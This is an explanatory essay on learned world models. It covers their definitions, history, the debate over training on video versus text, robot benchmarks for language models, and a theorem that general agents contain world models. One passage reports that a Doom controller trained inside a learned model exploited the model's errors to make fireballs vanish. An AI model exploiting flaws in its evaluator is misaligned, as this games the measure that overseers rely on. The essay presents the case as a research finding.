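# World models trained on video and sensor data as a path to general intelligence

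## What is a world model, and what would make one general-purpose?

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Researchers build world models so that a machine can work out where an action would lead before taking it. Early ones each covered a single maze or video game. A general-purpose world model would work across many environments, tasks and robot bodies, and some researchers believe general intelligence needs one.

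### A cup near the edge of a table

Suppose a cup stands three centimetres from the edge of a table, and a robot arm has to move it to the middle. The *state* of this small world is everything true of it at a given moment, including where the cup and the arm are, how fast each is moving, how heavy the cup is, and how slippery the table is. The robot has access only to *observations*, the part of the state that its sensors record. Here, these are a camera image and some readings from its joints. The image shows the near side of the cup but not whether there is coffee inside. An *action* is whatever the robot can set. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the action for a typical arm as seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper.

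Two probability distributions tie these together. The first is the transition:

p(s' | s, a)

It gives the probability of each possible next state s' when the current state is s and the robot takes action a (the bar reads "given"). It is a probability because the same nudge may slide the cup one time and tip it the next. The second gives the probability of each sensor reading o when the state is s:

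p(o | s)

Since the state is hidden, the robot has to estimate it from its history h, meaning all its observations and actions so far. Suppose it starts with even odds that the cup is full or empty. It pushes the cup lightly, and the cup barely moves. If a full cup barely moves four times in five and an empty one once in five, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a full cup at 80 percent. The push gave the robot information that the picture did not contain. Engineers have long done this kind of estimation for systems whose two distributions they know. A world model is for the harder case, where the distributions are unknown and a program must learn them from data.

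A camera image can contain millions of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the push. Many models therefore encode the observation into a *latent*, a compact list of numbers, and predict the next latent. (Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, train on latents without ever reconstructing the image.) A latent is different from the state, which is the actual condition of the table and the cup. The model computes the latent from sensor readings and may leave out something that matters, such as the coffee.

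A *policy* is the part of an agent that chooses actions from observations and a goal g, written π(a | h, g). A *rollout* is a chain of predictions. The model predicts where the cup will be after a first push, uses that prediction as the input for predicting the effect of a second push, and so on. The robot can run one rollout per candidate plan and reject those predicted to end with the cup on the floor. Because each prediction depends on the previous one, a small error in the first predicted position can become a large one by the tenth.

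### One joint distribution

A model that predicts the result of an action is a *forward model*, and its prediction is *action-conditioned*. An *inverse dynamics model* works the other way and infers which action led from one observation to the next. These two and the policy look like separate machines, but Zhu derives all three from a single joint distribution over the next action a and the next observation o'. The chain rule of probability splits that distribution in two ways:

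p(a, o' | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o' | h, a, g)

p(a, o' | h, g) = p(o' | h, g) × p(a | h, o', g)

The first line is the policy times the forward model. The second is a prediction of the future made without knowing the action, times the inverse dynamics model.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Imagine 100 recordings of people pushing cups that stand near an edge:

| | Cup stays | Cup falls | Total |
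|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Hard push | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The rows give the forward model, in which the cup falls 90 percent of the time after a hard push and 10 percent of the time after a gentle one. The right-hand column gives the policy of the people in the recordings, who pushed gently four times in five. The "falls" column gives the inverse dynamics model, in which 18 of the 26 falls, or 69 percent, followed a hard push. From *passive video*, meaning video with no record of the actions, a model could learn only what the bottom row shows about falling, which is that cups near edges fall 26 percent of the time.

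That last number is of little use to a robot deciding how hard to push, because it averages over whatever the people happened to do. Zhu points out that every predictor trained without actions has this limit. If half the pushes had been hard, the bottom row would have been 50 percent, while the forward model's 10 and 90 percent would not have changed. One network can learn several of these distributions together. Robot policies called world-action models do this, predicting both the coming scene and the robot's own actions.

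Most large models of this kind learn by *self-supervised prediction*. The training program withholds the next frame of a video, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model to reduce the error. The withheld frame is the right answer, so nobody has to label the data.

*Pre-training* is a long first round of such learning on broad data, before a shorter round on the task at hand. It is appealing for robotics because passive video is abundant, while recordings that include actions are expensive. Zhu hopes that knowledge from passive video may reduce how many of these recordings a robot needs.

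### From Craik's bridge to a dreamed video game

Craik (1943) proposed an early version of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation*, where he described thinking as a kind of modelling. A person can design a bridge in their mind and know that it will carry a train, without building several to see which collapse. In Craik's account, the thinker translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into events. An organism that carried in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose.

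Two of Craik's points about models still hold. The first is that a model need not look like what it represents. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations much as the tide does. The second is that every working model is an analogy, so it will break down at some point.

Around 1990 the idea entered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a program that learned a model of what each move did in each place and practised on it between real moves. Dyna used the same learning rule for real and imagined steps. Sutton tested it in a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the program generally found the best route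 by its fourth trip.

Imagined steps speed up learning because they let the program extend what it knows backwards from the goal without actually moving. Without them, the first trip teaches it only about the last square before the goal, and each later trip adds one more square.

Sutton then altered the maze partway through. After the short route closed, one version of Dyna earned almost no more reward, while two others found the long way round after about 800 steps. In a separate test a shortcut opened, and only a version with a bonus for trying actions it had long neglected found it. A world model can stay out of date indefinitely if the agent never takes an action that would expose the error.

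Dyna stored what it learned in tables and always received its exact square as input. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, also from 1990, relied on neither. One neural network learned to predict the agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and a second network, the controller, chose the actions. The training procedure could trace predicted pain back through the first network to the controller's settings and adjust them.

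The results were mixed. In one task the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without receiving the speed of either as input. At first it failed after about 25 time steps, and within a few hundred trials it sometimes lasted more than 1,000. But the best of these results came when the experimenters replaced the learned model with hand-written equations of motion. Schmidhuber also described a "deadlock", similar to the trap in Sutton's maze, in which the controller repeats one action and the model never learns what the others would do.

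Learned models became good enough to replace a whole video game in Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. Their agent had three parts:

- a vision network that compressed each frame into a latent of 32 or 64 numbers, depending on the game;
- a memory network that took the latent, the action and its own running summary of the past, and output a probability distribution over the next latent;
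- a controller that picked the action, so small that in the racing game it had 867 parameters against more than four million in the vision network.

The training data were 10,000 episodes of random play, with the actions recorded. In the racing game, the full agent averaged 906 points, just over the 900 that counted as solving it, and a version without the memory network averaged 632.

The second game was a scene from *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game. There it survived about 1,100 frames on average. The threshold for success was 750.

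The dream also failed to match the game in places, as Craik would have expected. In early runs the controller found a way of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which works only in the dream. How much it could exploit such errors depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired at all. The controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 frames in the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. At 1.15, the dream was harder and less predictable, and the controller survived 918 frames there and 1,092 in the real game, though the real score varied a great deal from trial to trial. A high score inside a learned model is therefore weak evidence of real skill, because the agent may have learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

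### A disputed term

The learned models in all three of these projects took an action and predicted what came next. By 2026 people were also using the term "world model" for many other things, and Fortune (2026) reported on computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's attempt to clear up the confusion. Her essay, *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026), starts from the loop of action, state and observation and sorts systems by which of the three they output.

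*Renderers* output observations, meaning images for people to look at. Li includes text-to-video generators and interactive systems such as Google's Genie 3 in this category. A renderer may generate a city that looks flawless from above but becomes incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. *Simulators* output state, meaning geometry and physics that another program can compute with. *Planners* output actions.

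Li thinks all three rely on the same underlying understanding: a model that can draw a cup from any angle should, in principle, also be able to predict what a push will do to it and plan a hand movement to pick it up. Li ranks simulators as the most consequential, arguing that geometry and physics determine both how things look and what actions do to them. World Labs, the company Li co-founded, markets its product Marble as a first step towards simulation, so Li has a commercial interest in this ranking, though the reasoning may still be right.

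The division describes companies' products well, but it is loose as a definition. The planners include vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models pre-trained on images and text. Such a policy can turn an image directly into a motor command without predicting anything about the cup, in which case it is not a world model in the older sense.

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) are much stricter in *Critiques of World Models*. They say a world model should simulate all the "actionable possibilities" of the real world, for use in reasoning and acting. They write the model as the transition p(s' | s, a), so the next state depends on the action as well as the current state. They exclude video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which produce one fixed sequence and don't let a user ask what would have happened if the robot had pushed more gently. In the table of pushes, they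 require the rows, and such a generator provides only the bottom line. Interactive game models such as Genie 2 do respond to actions, but Xing and colleagues criticize them for working only in narrow settings and staying coherent for only a minute or two of play.

Xing and colleagues want the model to simulate all possibilities, and to cover emotions, social situations, military tactics and biological evolution as well as physical events such as a falling cup. No finite system will do that, so simulating all possibilities makes more sense as an ambition than as a test that a system could pass.

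A third definition starts from that limit. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. Nobody has the computing power to reproduce those transitions in full, so a model has to discard most of the detail. The team objects that Li's renderers, simulators and planners are three ways of getting outputs from an internal representation, and that classifying the outputs does not explain what the representation is or how to build it. This objection seems correct, and Li partly concedes it in the remark about projections.

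Compression requires choosing what to keep. The Shanghai team would discard variation in lighting and texture and retain the causal structure that control requires. But in the cup example, a glint on the surface of the coffee is a lighting detail and also the best evidence in the image that the cup is full. Which details are safe to drop depends on what the agent will have to do, so the definition needs a purpose from outside. Zhu supplies one, calling a latent *control-sufficient* if an agent that acts on the latent alone can do as well as one with the entire history.

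The three definitions differ less in practice than their wording suggests. All three groups describe the same loop, and the Shanghai team also wants predictions of what happens under intervention, even though its one-sentence definition does not mention actions. The groups mainly disagree about whether a system that only continues a video is a world model. Li counts it as one, under the label "renderer", while Xing and colleagues do not. The Shanghai team calls large video generators a route to learning physical regularities but says that not all of them are world models in the strict, decision-centred sense. A clear advantage of the stricter usage is that anyone can test whether a system qualifies by changing only the action and checking whether the prediction changes in the right way.

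### General-purpose

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent played two games and needed two world models, each trained from nothing. Zhu takes the "world" in "world model" to signal a wider ambition, knowledge that is useful across many settings, and writes the goal as finding a policy π that achieves

max E[ Σ r(s, a) ]

where r is the reward for the task at hand, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and the average E runs over many environments and many tasks. A policy that does brilliantly in one kitchen and fails in the next scores badly. The formula grades the policy, and the world model earns its place by what it contributes to that score.

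The first requirement is transfer across environments. If the table is covered with a cloth, the same push moves the cup less far. A general model has to infer the new friction from the first push or two without being told, just as the robot in the earlier example inferred the coffee. Xing and colleagues are optimistic about such transfer because different settings share mechanisms. For example, they argue that a scuba diver's experience of moving under water would probably help on the moon. This is a reasonable intuition about people, but experiments need to test whether it holds for neural networks.

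A forward model is easier to reuse across tasks than a policy because how a cup slides does not depend on why someone pushed it. A policy trained to centre cups is no help for sweeping them into a bin, but a forward model that predicts the slide correctly can work for both tasks, provided its training included the right kinds of pushes.

The *embodiment*, the particular robot body with its own sensors and joints, may be the most awkward of the three because the input itself changes meaning from one body to another. Seven numbers that specify a gripper's position have no meaning for a drone or a five-fingered hand. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, as Zhu describes it, gives each body its own small linear map from its action format into a shared latent space, and uses one large model for all of them. Gravity and friction are the same for every robot, so a good part of what the model learns ought to carry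 over. Zhu leaves open how much does, and how much adaptation each new body will need.

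## Why train on video and other sensor data rather than on text alone?

Most of today's leading AI is built on text. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in writing collected from the internet. Yann LeCun thinks this approach will never lead to human-level intelligence. He developed the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and then left to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. His best-known argument against relying on text is a calculation.

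### A child's eyes and the internet's text

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, lists most of the inputs. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online, at about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun, supplies the rate at which the eyes deliver data. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so two eyes deliver 2 megabytes a second. That gives:

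text: 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both to 100 terabytes. He also says one person would need about 400,000 years to read the text, which is roughly right for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) says that a child has taken in more data than the chatbot, but the calculation shows that the two amounts are only roughly equal. The calculation is more useful for comparing the supply of text and video. Developers have already used most of the public text, whereas a thousand cameras can record another 16,000 hours of video in sixteen hours.

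The figure for the optic nerve is uncertain. Other estimates run from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would put the child's total at 7 to 72 terabytes. At the low end, the child would have taken in about a tenth as much data as the language model.

A more serious problem is that visual data is redundant, so counting bytes exaggerates how much anyone learns by looking. If a child looks at an untouched cup for an hour, the eyes deliver 7.2 gigabytes at LeCun's rate, but a sentence of sixty bytes ("the cup stood on the table for an hour and nobody touched it") conveys nearly everything that happened. Text packs far more information into each byte because writers leave out what readers can fill in for themselves.

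A learner needs some redundancy, because self-supervised prediction works only when one part of the data helps to predict another. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, so a model would learn nothing from trying to predict its next bit. Video is redundant because, for example, a cup is still there a second later, or reappears after a hand passes in front of it. This regularity is also elementary physics, but a model needs to learn it only once. The ten-thousandth hour of a motionless cup adds almost nothing, so the variety of events in the video matters more than the number of hours or terabytes.

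A related argument compares the number of words a child takes in with the amount of text used to train a model. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay hosted by Wellesley College, assumes that a child takes in 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which its author considers a ludicrously high estimate. That comes to 105 million words by the age of four. A training set of 20 trillion tokens is about 190,000 times as large.

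LeCun's calculation suggests that what the child sees accounts for the difference. The essay instead attributes it to the way current systems learn, which it describes as unlike the way a general intelligence would. If that is right, such systems might use video as inefficiently as they use text. Children born blind are also a problem for LeCun's calculation, since they learn to talk and reason without any of those 115 terabytes. But they still have touch, hearing and their own movements, so their case is much stronger evidence against the special importance of vision than against the value of sensor data in general.

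### What sentences leave out

To lift a cup, a robot has to squeeze hard enough for friction to hold it. If two fingers press on opposite sides, each with force N, the cup stays up when

2μN ≥ mg

where m is the cup's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup. For a 300-gram cup and a μ of 0.5, each finger must press with about 3 newtons. If condensation halves the friction, the force needed rises to 6 newtons. Physics textbooks contain this formula, and a language model can apply it. But no text records the friction of this particular cup at this moment. A person judges it from the wet shine on the surface and the first hint of a slip.

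LeCun argues that much of human knowledge and thought has nothing to do with language, and that people overrate machines that express themselves well. According to Brown University's (2026) report on a talk he gave, world models should learn instead from images, video, audio, scientific data and other noisy inputs that developers of language models tend to ignore.

Fei-Fei Li makes a similar case for *spatial intelligence*, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Words rarely specify the geometry and physics that she considers most important. For example, "a mug near the edge of the table" fits many arrangements, and a gripper can reach the handle in only some of them.

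The best data for robots come from people operating them by remote control, but Gamble points out that the supply depends on how many robots a company owns and how many hours its operators can work. Some companies therefore look for data that fall between these recordings and passive video. Generalist, a robotics company, has trained on roughly 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wore during everyday tasks.

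The best reply is that text contains more physics than this argument implies. People have written down the equations of physics, but also how heavy things are, what breaks, what spills and which way a door opens. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that a language model "already has a very good world model", although researchers do not understand how it works. Kanazawa doubts, however, that general intelligence is possible unless a system takes in a continuous stream of input and updates its picture of the world as it goes.

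Few leading models still learn from text alone. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, a profile of one of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra accepts both text and images but outputs only text. An argument against training on text alone therefore doesn't apply to many of the systems that LeCun wants to replace. The remaining dispute is mostly about the training task. One side adds pictures to a system that predicts tokens, while the other trains a system to predict what an action will do to the world.

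A model that can process images does not necessarily understand movement. Scientific American cites a benchmark from a 2025 conference in which models that handle both images and text scored close to chance at telling one motion path from another. Those models are now several generations old, so current ones may do better, but the result suggests that models don't acquire this skill automatically.

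The case for touch has also weakened a little. An interviewee in another Scientific American article visited the robotics company Physical Intelligence and expected its robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The robots had none and learned both tasks by vision, from many demonstrations. This supports training on video, but it also means a robot may not need every sense a person has.

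### Cats, children and driving lessons

Animals were moving, hunting and climbing for hundreds of millions of years before any of them spoke. Proponents of world models infer that physical understanding comes first and that language rests on it. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that LeCun put a version of this argument to Elon Musk on 22 November 2026, after Musk had welcomed an AI proof of a famous mathematical conjecture as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Companies with billions of hours of data still do not have level-5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere, in all conditions. LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old or, he implied, a cat can do without training.

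One reader objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun could accept that, since he wants machines to have years of watching the world too. Another replied that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. That is a fair objection to using level 5 as the standard, because a car can be very useful even if it can't drive everywhere.

The driving example also undercuts LeCun's argument about the quantity of data. If billions of hours of driving data have not produced a level-5 car, the problem is not a shortage of data. LeCun can answer that carmakers are training the wrong kind of model, and he may be right, but then the comparison of terabytes gives his argument little support.

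Superinteressante's *ChatGPT aprende a dirigir carro* describes how three programmers connected a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to the steering and pedals of a Toyota Corolla. After a few attempts, it completed a small course of cones in a car park. Two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, got no further than halfway. The course was much easier than city traffic, but a reader of LeCun's remarks might not have expected a chatbot to complete it.

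The history of animals proves that physical skill does not require language. A cat, for example, can catch a mouse even though it has no language and cannot do algebra. This history does not prove that every other kind of intelligence requires physical skill, and language models do research mathematics without any physical skill.

Machines have also acquired physical abilities in a different order from animals. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing, faster than the human world record. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult for a robot.

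Animals also inherit part of their ability. A foal stands within hours of birth, when it has seen almost nothing. Much of its ability came from evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction rather than for predicting withheld frames of video. The animal argument is therefore decent evidence that a physical world is a good place to become intelligent, but weak evidence for any particular way of training a machine.

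### LeCun and the language-model camp

When Gamble asked whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence or something like it, LeCun answered "Absolutely no". He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics because, in his view, reasoning in those fields is mostly manipulating symbols. For everything else, he believes that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and search among possible plans, and that language models cannot do this prediction at all. Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which he considers a very inefficient workaround.

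Google DeepMind's October 2026 announcement of Genie 4, a model that generates interactive video, described understanding and simulating the world as "a crucial aspect of building AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* quotes the passage and adds that Genie 4 relies on Google's Gemini language models. DeepMind is therefore pursuing both kinds of model, and its statement doesn't endorse LeCun's stronger view that language models are a dead end. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* treats the talk of AGI largely as marketing and objects that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without knowing any physics.

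Investors have put a lot of money into the alternative. AMI Labs raised a reported $1 billion in its first round, according to Dina, and Gamble's firm is among its backers. Li's company, World Labs, raised $1 billion in February 2026 from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. In September it agreed to sell itself to AMD for about $8.2 billion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. AMD will pay entirely in stock and expects to complete the deal by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*.

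Opponents of this view expect language models to suffice once reinforcement learning has trained them further. They argue that predicting text well already takes some knowledge of causes. A model that has to continue "the glass slid off the table and" will do better if it has learned that glasses fall and break. Reinforcement learning then lets the model practice on problems whose answers a program can check. An agent that edits and runs software observes the consequences of its own actions thousands of times, which is much closer to the training LeCun proposes than reading is. A theorem also shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody designed it to.

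This camp can also point out that sceptics have often cited failures that did not last. One reader who answered LeCun compared the post about cats to the way people mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

The strongest evidence for language models in 2026 came from mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the field, found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. On the day of the release, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which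 concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one that OpenAI had published in September. None of this work, including the work on fluid flow, required a world model trained on video.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. This is more relevant to whether AI can replace mathematicians than to whether it needs training on video and sensor data, because Alpöge's guidance was mathematical and gave Claude no experience of the physical world.

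LeCun makes an exception for mathematics, so the proofs do not contradict LeCun's view as stated. There is also good reason to think mathematics might be special, because Lean provides a perfect transition function, which robots lack. The state is what remains to be proved, the action is a step in the proof, and Lean computes the next state with certainty, with little computation and as many times as needed. Nobody has such a program for a kitchen. Success with Lean may therefore be weak evidence about settings where consequences are slow to appear and hard to check. Understanding AI raises the same doubt when it imagines a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

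Still, the proofs weaken the stronger versions of LeCun's position. They show that reasoning at the highest level does not require physical experience, at least of the kind that video provides. They also make it hard to accept that language models cannot look ahead at all, since a system with that limitation would be unlikely to complete an argument of that size.

Language models could also lead to general intelligence indirectly. If they speed up AI research, which Understanding AI describes as possible but unproven, they could help engineers build the models of the physical world that language models lack. The finished system would then contain such models, as LeCun argues, but language models would have been the quickest way to get there, contrary to his view.

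### Language models at the controls of a humanoid

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the language-model camp's hopes on physical tasks, though only in simulation. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine models control of a virtual Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models directed the robot by writing and running code. A separate controller kept it balanced, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

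The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then faced ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing the packages in the way. In the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

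Most of the failures were in handling objects. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models combined got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. When a robot did carry a box to the shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although their instructions included a warning that it was fragile. They could presumably interpret the warning but lacked the skill to act on it.

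This is roughly what proponents of sensor data would predict. A model can learn from text which keys make up a melody, but text is a poor way to learn how to place three fingers around a plate. The conveyor task does not quite fit this prediction, because seating a part properly takes physical precision and Astra did it every time.

In the test, the language model handled the reasoning and a separate system handled the balance, whereas LeCun expects language to end up as the interface to a separate system that does the reasoning. Anthropic found the same arrangement as in the test to be the most productive in its own robot tests. It reports that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

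In other tests too, these models had more trouble handling objects than knowing what to do with them. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average, ahead of models built specially for robots. Astra did very well on tasks that need book learning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but badly on tasks that need precision, where the specialised models were better. With a couple more precision tasks in the set, another model might have had the highest average.

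Longer jobs are even harder. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) describes Robots' Last Exam, in which models had to complete 16 whole workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five with freely floating grippers and a movable camera. When the models had to control a simulated robot with the limits of a real body, none of the nine models completed any. Fable had completed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks. At that rate, five independent steps in a row would succeed only about 6 percent of the time, so compounding small failures could explain much of the drop.

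It is hard to say how far these results reflect a missing world model, because performance also depends heavily on how the model connects to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at a median of 16.6 minutes. New software let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without waiting for a fresh response each time. With that software, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, at a median of 4 minutes, and the average computing cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so some of what looks like a poor understanding of the physical world probably comes from poor control software.

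Artificial Analysis tested only language models, so its results cannot show whether a robot with a video-trained world model would have loaded the dishwasher. RoboDojo included specialised robot models, but many such models are pre-trained on images and text, and their advantage in precision may come from robot demonstrations rather than video. Specialised robots have not mastered housework either. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes that they still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

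## Does every generally capable agent need a world model?

Some robot policies act without a separate part that predicts the future. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. If Brooks was right, developers could reach general intelligence without solving the hard problem of modelling the world.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, at least in a simplified mathematical setting, any agent that can achieve a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. A short program can recover that model using only the actions the agent would choose.

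### The conditions

The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities p(s' | s, a) that stay the same over time. The agent must observe the whole state and have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. Every state must also be reachable from every other through some sequence of actions. An environment where a robot moves a cup can meet this condition if the robot can always put the cup back, but not if the cup can break, because no action will restore it.

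A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to know roughly how likely each option is to work.

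The agent can be imperfect. Its failure rate δ limits its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 percent of the time. The theorem requires this for all goals up to a certain depth, although the proof uses only a few of them. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's design or training.

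### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose that a gentle push from a marked spot moves the cup to the centre of the table with probability 0.7. An experimenter who does not know this number can work it out from the agent's choices. The agent will push the cup ten times, returning it to the marked spot after each push, and it has to pick one of two goals:

- raise the arm first, then get the cup to the centre at most k times in 10;
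- lower the arm first, then get the cup to the centre more than k times in 10.

The first movement commits the agent to one of the two. After that it cannot improve its odds. It can always return the cup and has no time limit, so its success depends only on how the ten pushes turn out. The number of successes X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = r) = 10! / (r! (10 − r)!) × 0.7^r × 0.3^(10 − r)

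Adding up these probabilities gives the odds for each k:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

The experimenter asks the question for each k in turn. A perfect agent lowers its arm for every k up to 6 and raises it from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 0.7. The estimate is rough because the agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, it would switch at 70, and the range would narrow to 0.694 to 0.704.

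The experimenter only needs to see the agent's first movement in each case, so the agent never has to make the pushes. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, the experimenter can recover the whole transition function. The experimenter supplied only the questions, so the information must have been in the agent's policy.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With a δ of 0.5, it could make the wrong choice at 6 or 7, where the worse option still has more than half the success rate of the better one. At 5 and 8 the worse option has less than a fifth of that rate, so the agent has to choose correctly. It will therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8.

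### Deeper goals, smaller errors

Richens and colleagues turn this reasoning into a bound on the error of the recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability and n is the depth of the goals. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push counts as two sub-goals (making the push and getting the required result) and the opening movement counts as one. For a perfect agent and a P of 0.7, the bound is 0.14 at depth 21, 0.046 at depth 201 and 0.014 at depth 2,001. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. When δ is close to zero and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

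Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with a δ of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has the same bound at depth 2,001 as a perfect agent at depth 201. An agent that achieves very long goals even occasionally must therefore have accurate information about its environment.

Rare events are an exception. With 100 pushes, a perfect agent makes the same choices whether the probability is zero or anything below about 0.7 percent. So if the cup tips over once in a thousand pushes, the agent could pass the whole test without knowing that this can happen.

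The goals in the proof are also cumbersome. For ten pushes, the two alternatives together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that goals with two possible sequences are enough. For example, the agent can choose between three successes in a row and a single failure. If the probability of success is 0.7, the three successes have a 34 percent chance and the failure has a 30 percent chance, so the agent should choose the successes. Four successes in a row have only a 24 percent chance, so the agent should then choose the failure. These two choices place the probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

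Richens and colleagues used these simpler goals in an experiment. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth to 600 made almost no difference for the least experienced agents, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents themselves had learned.

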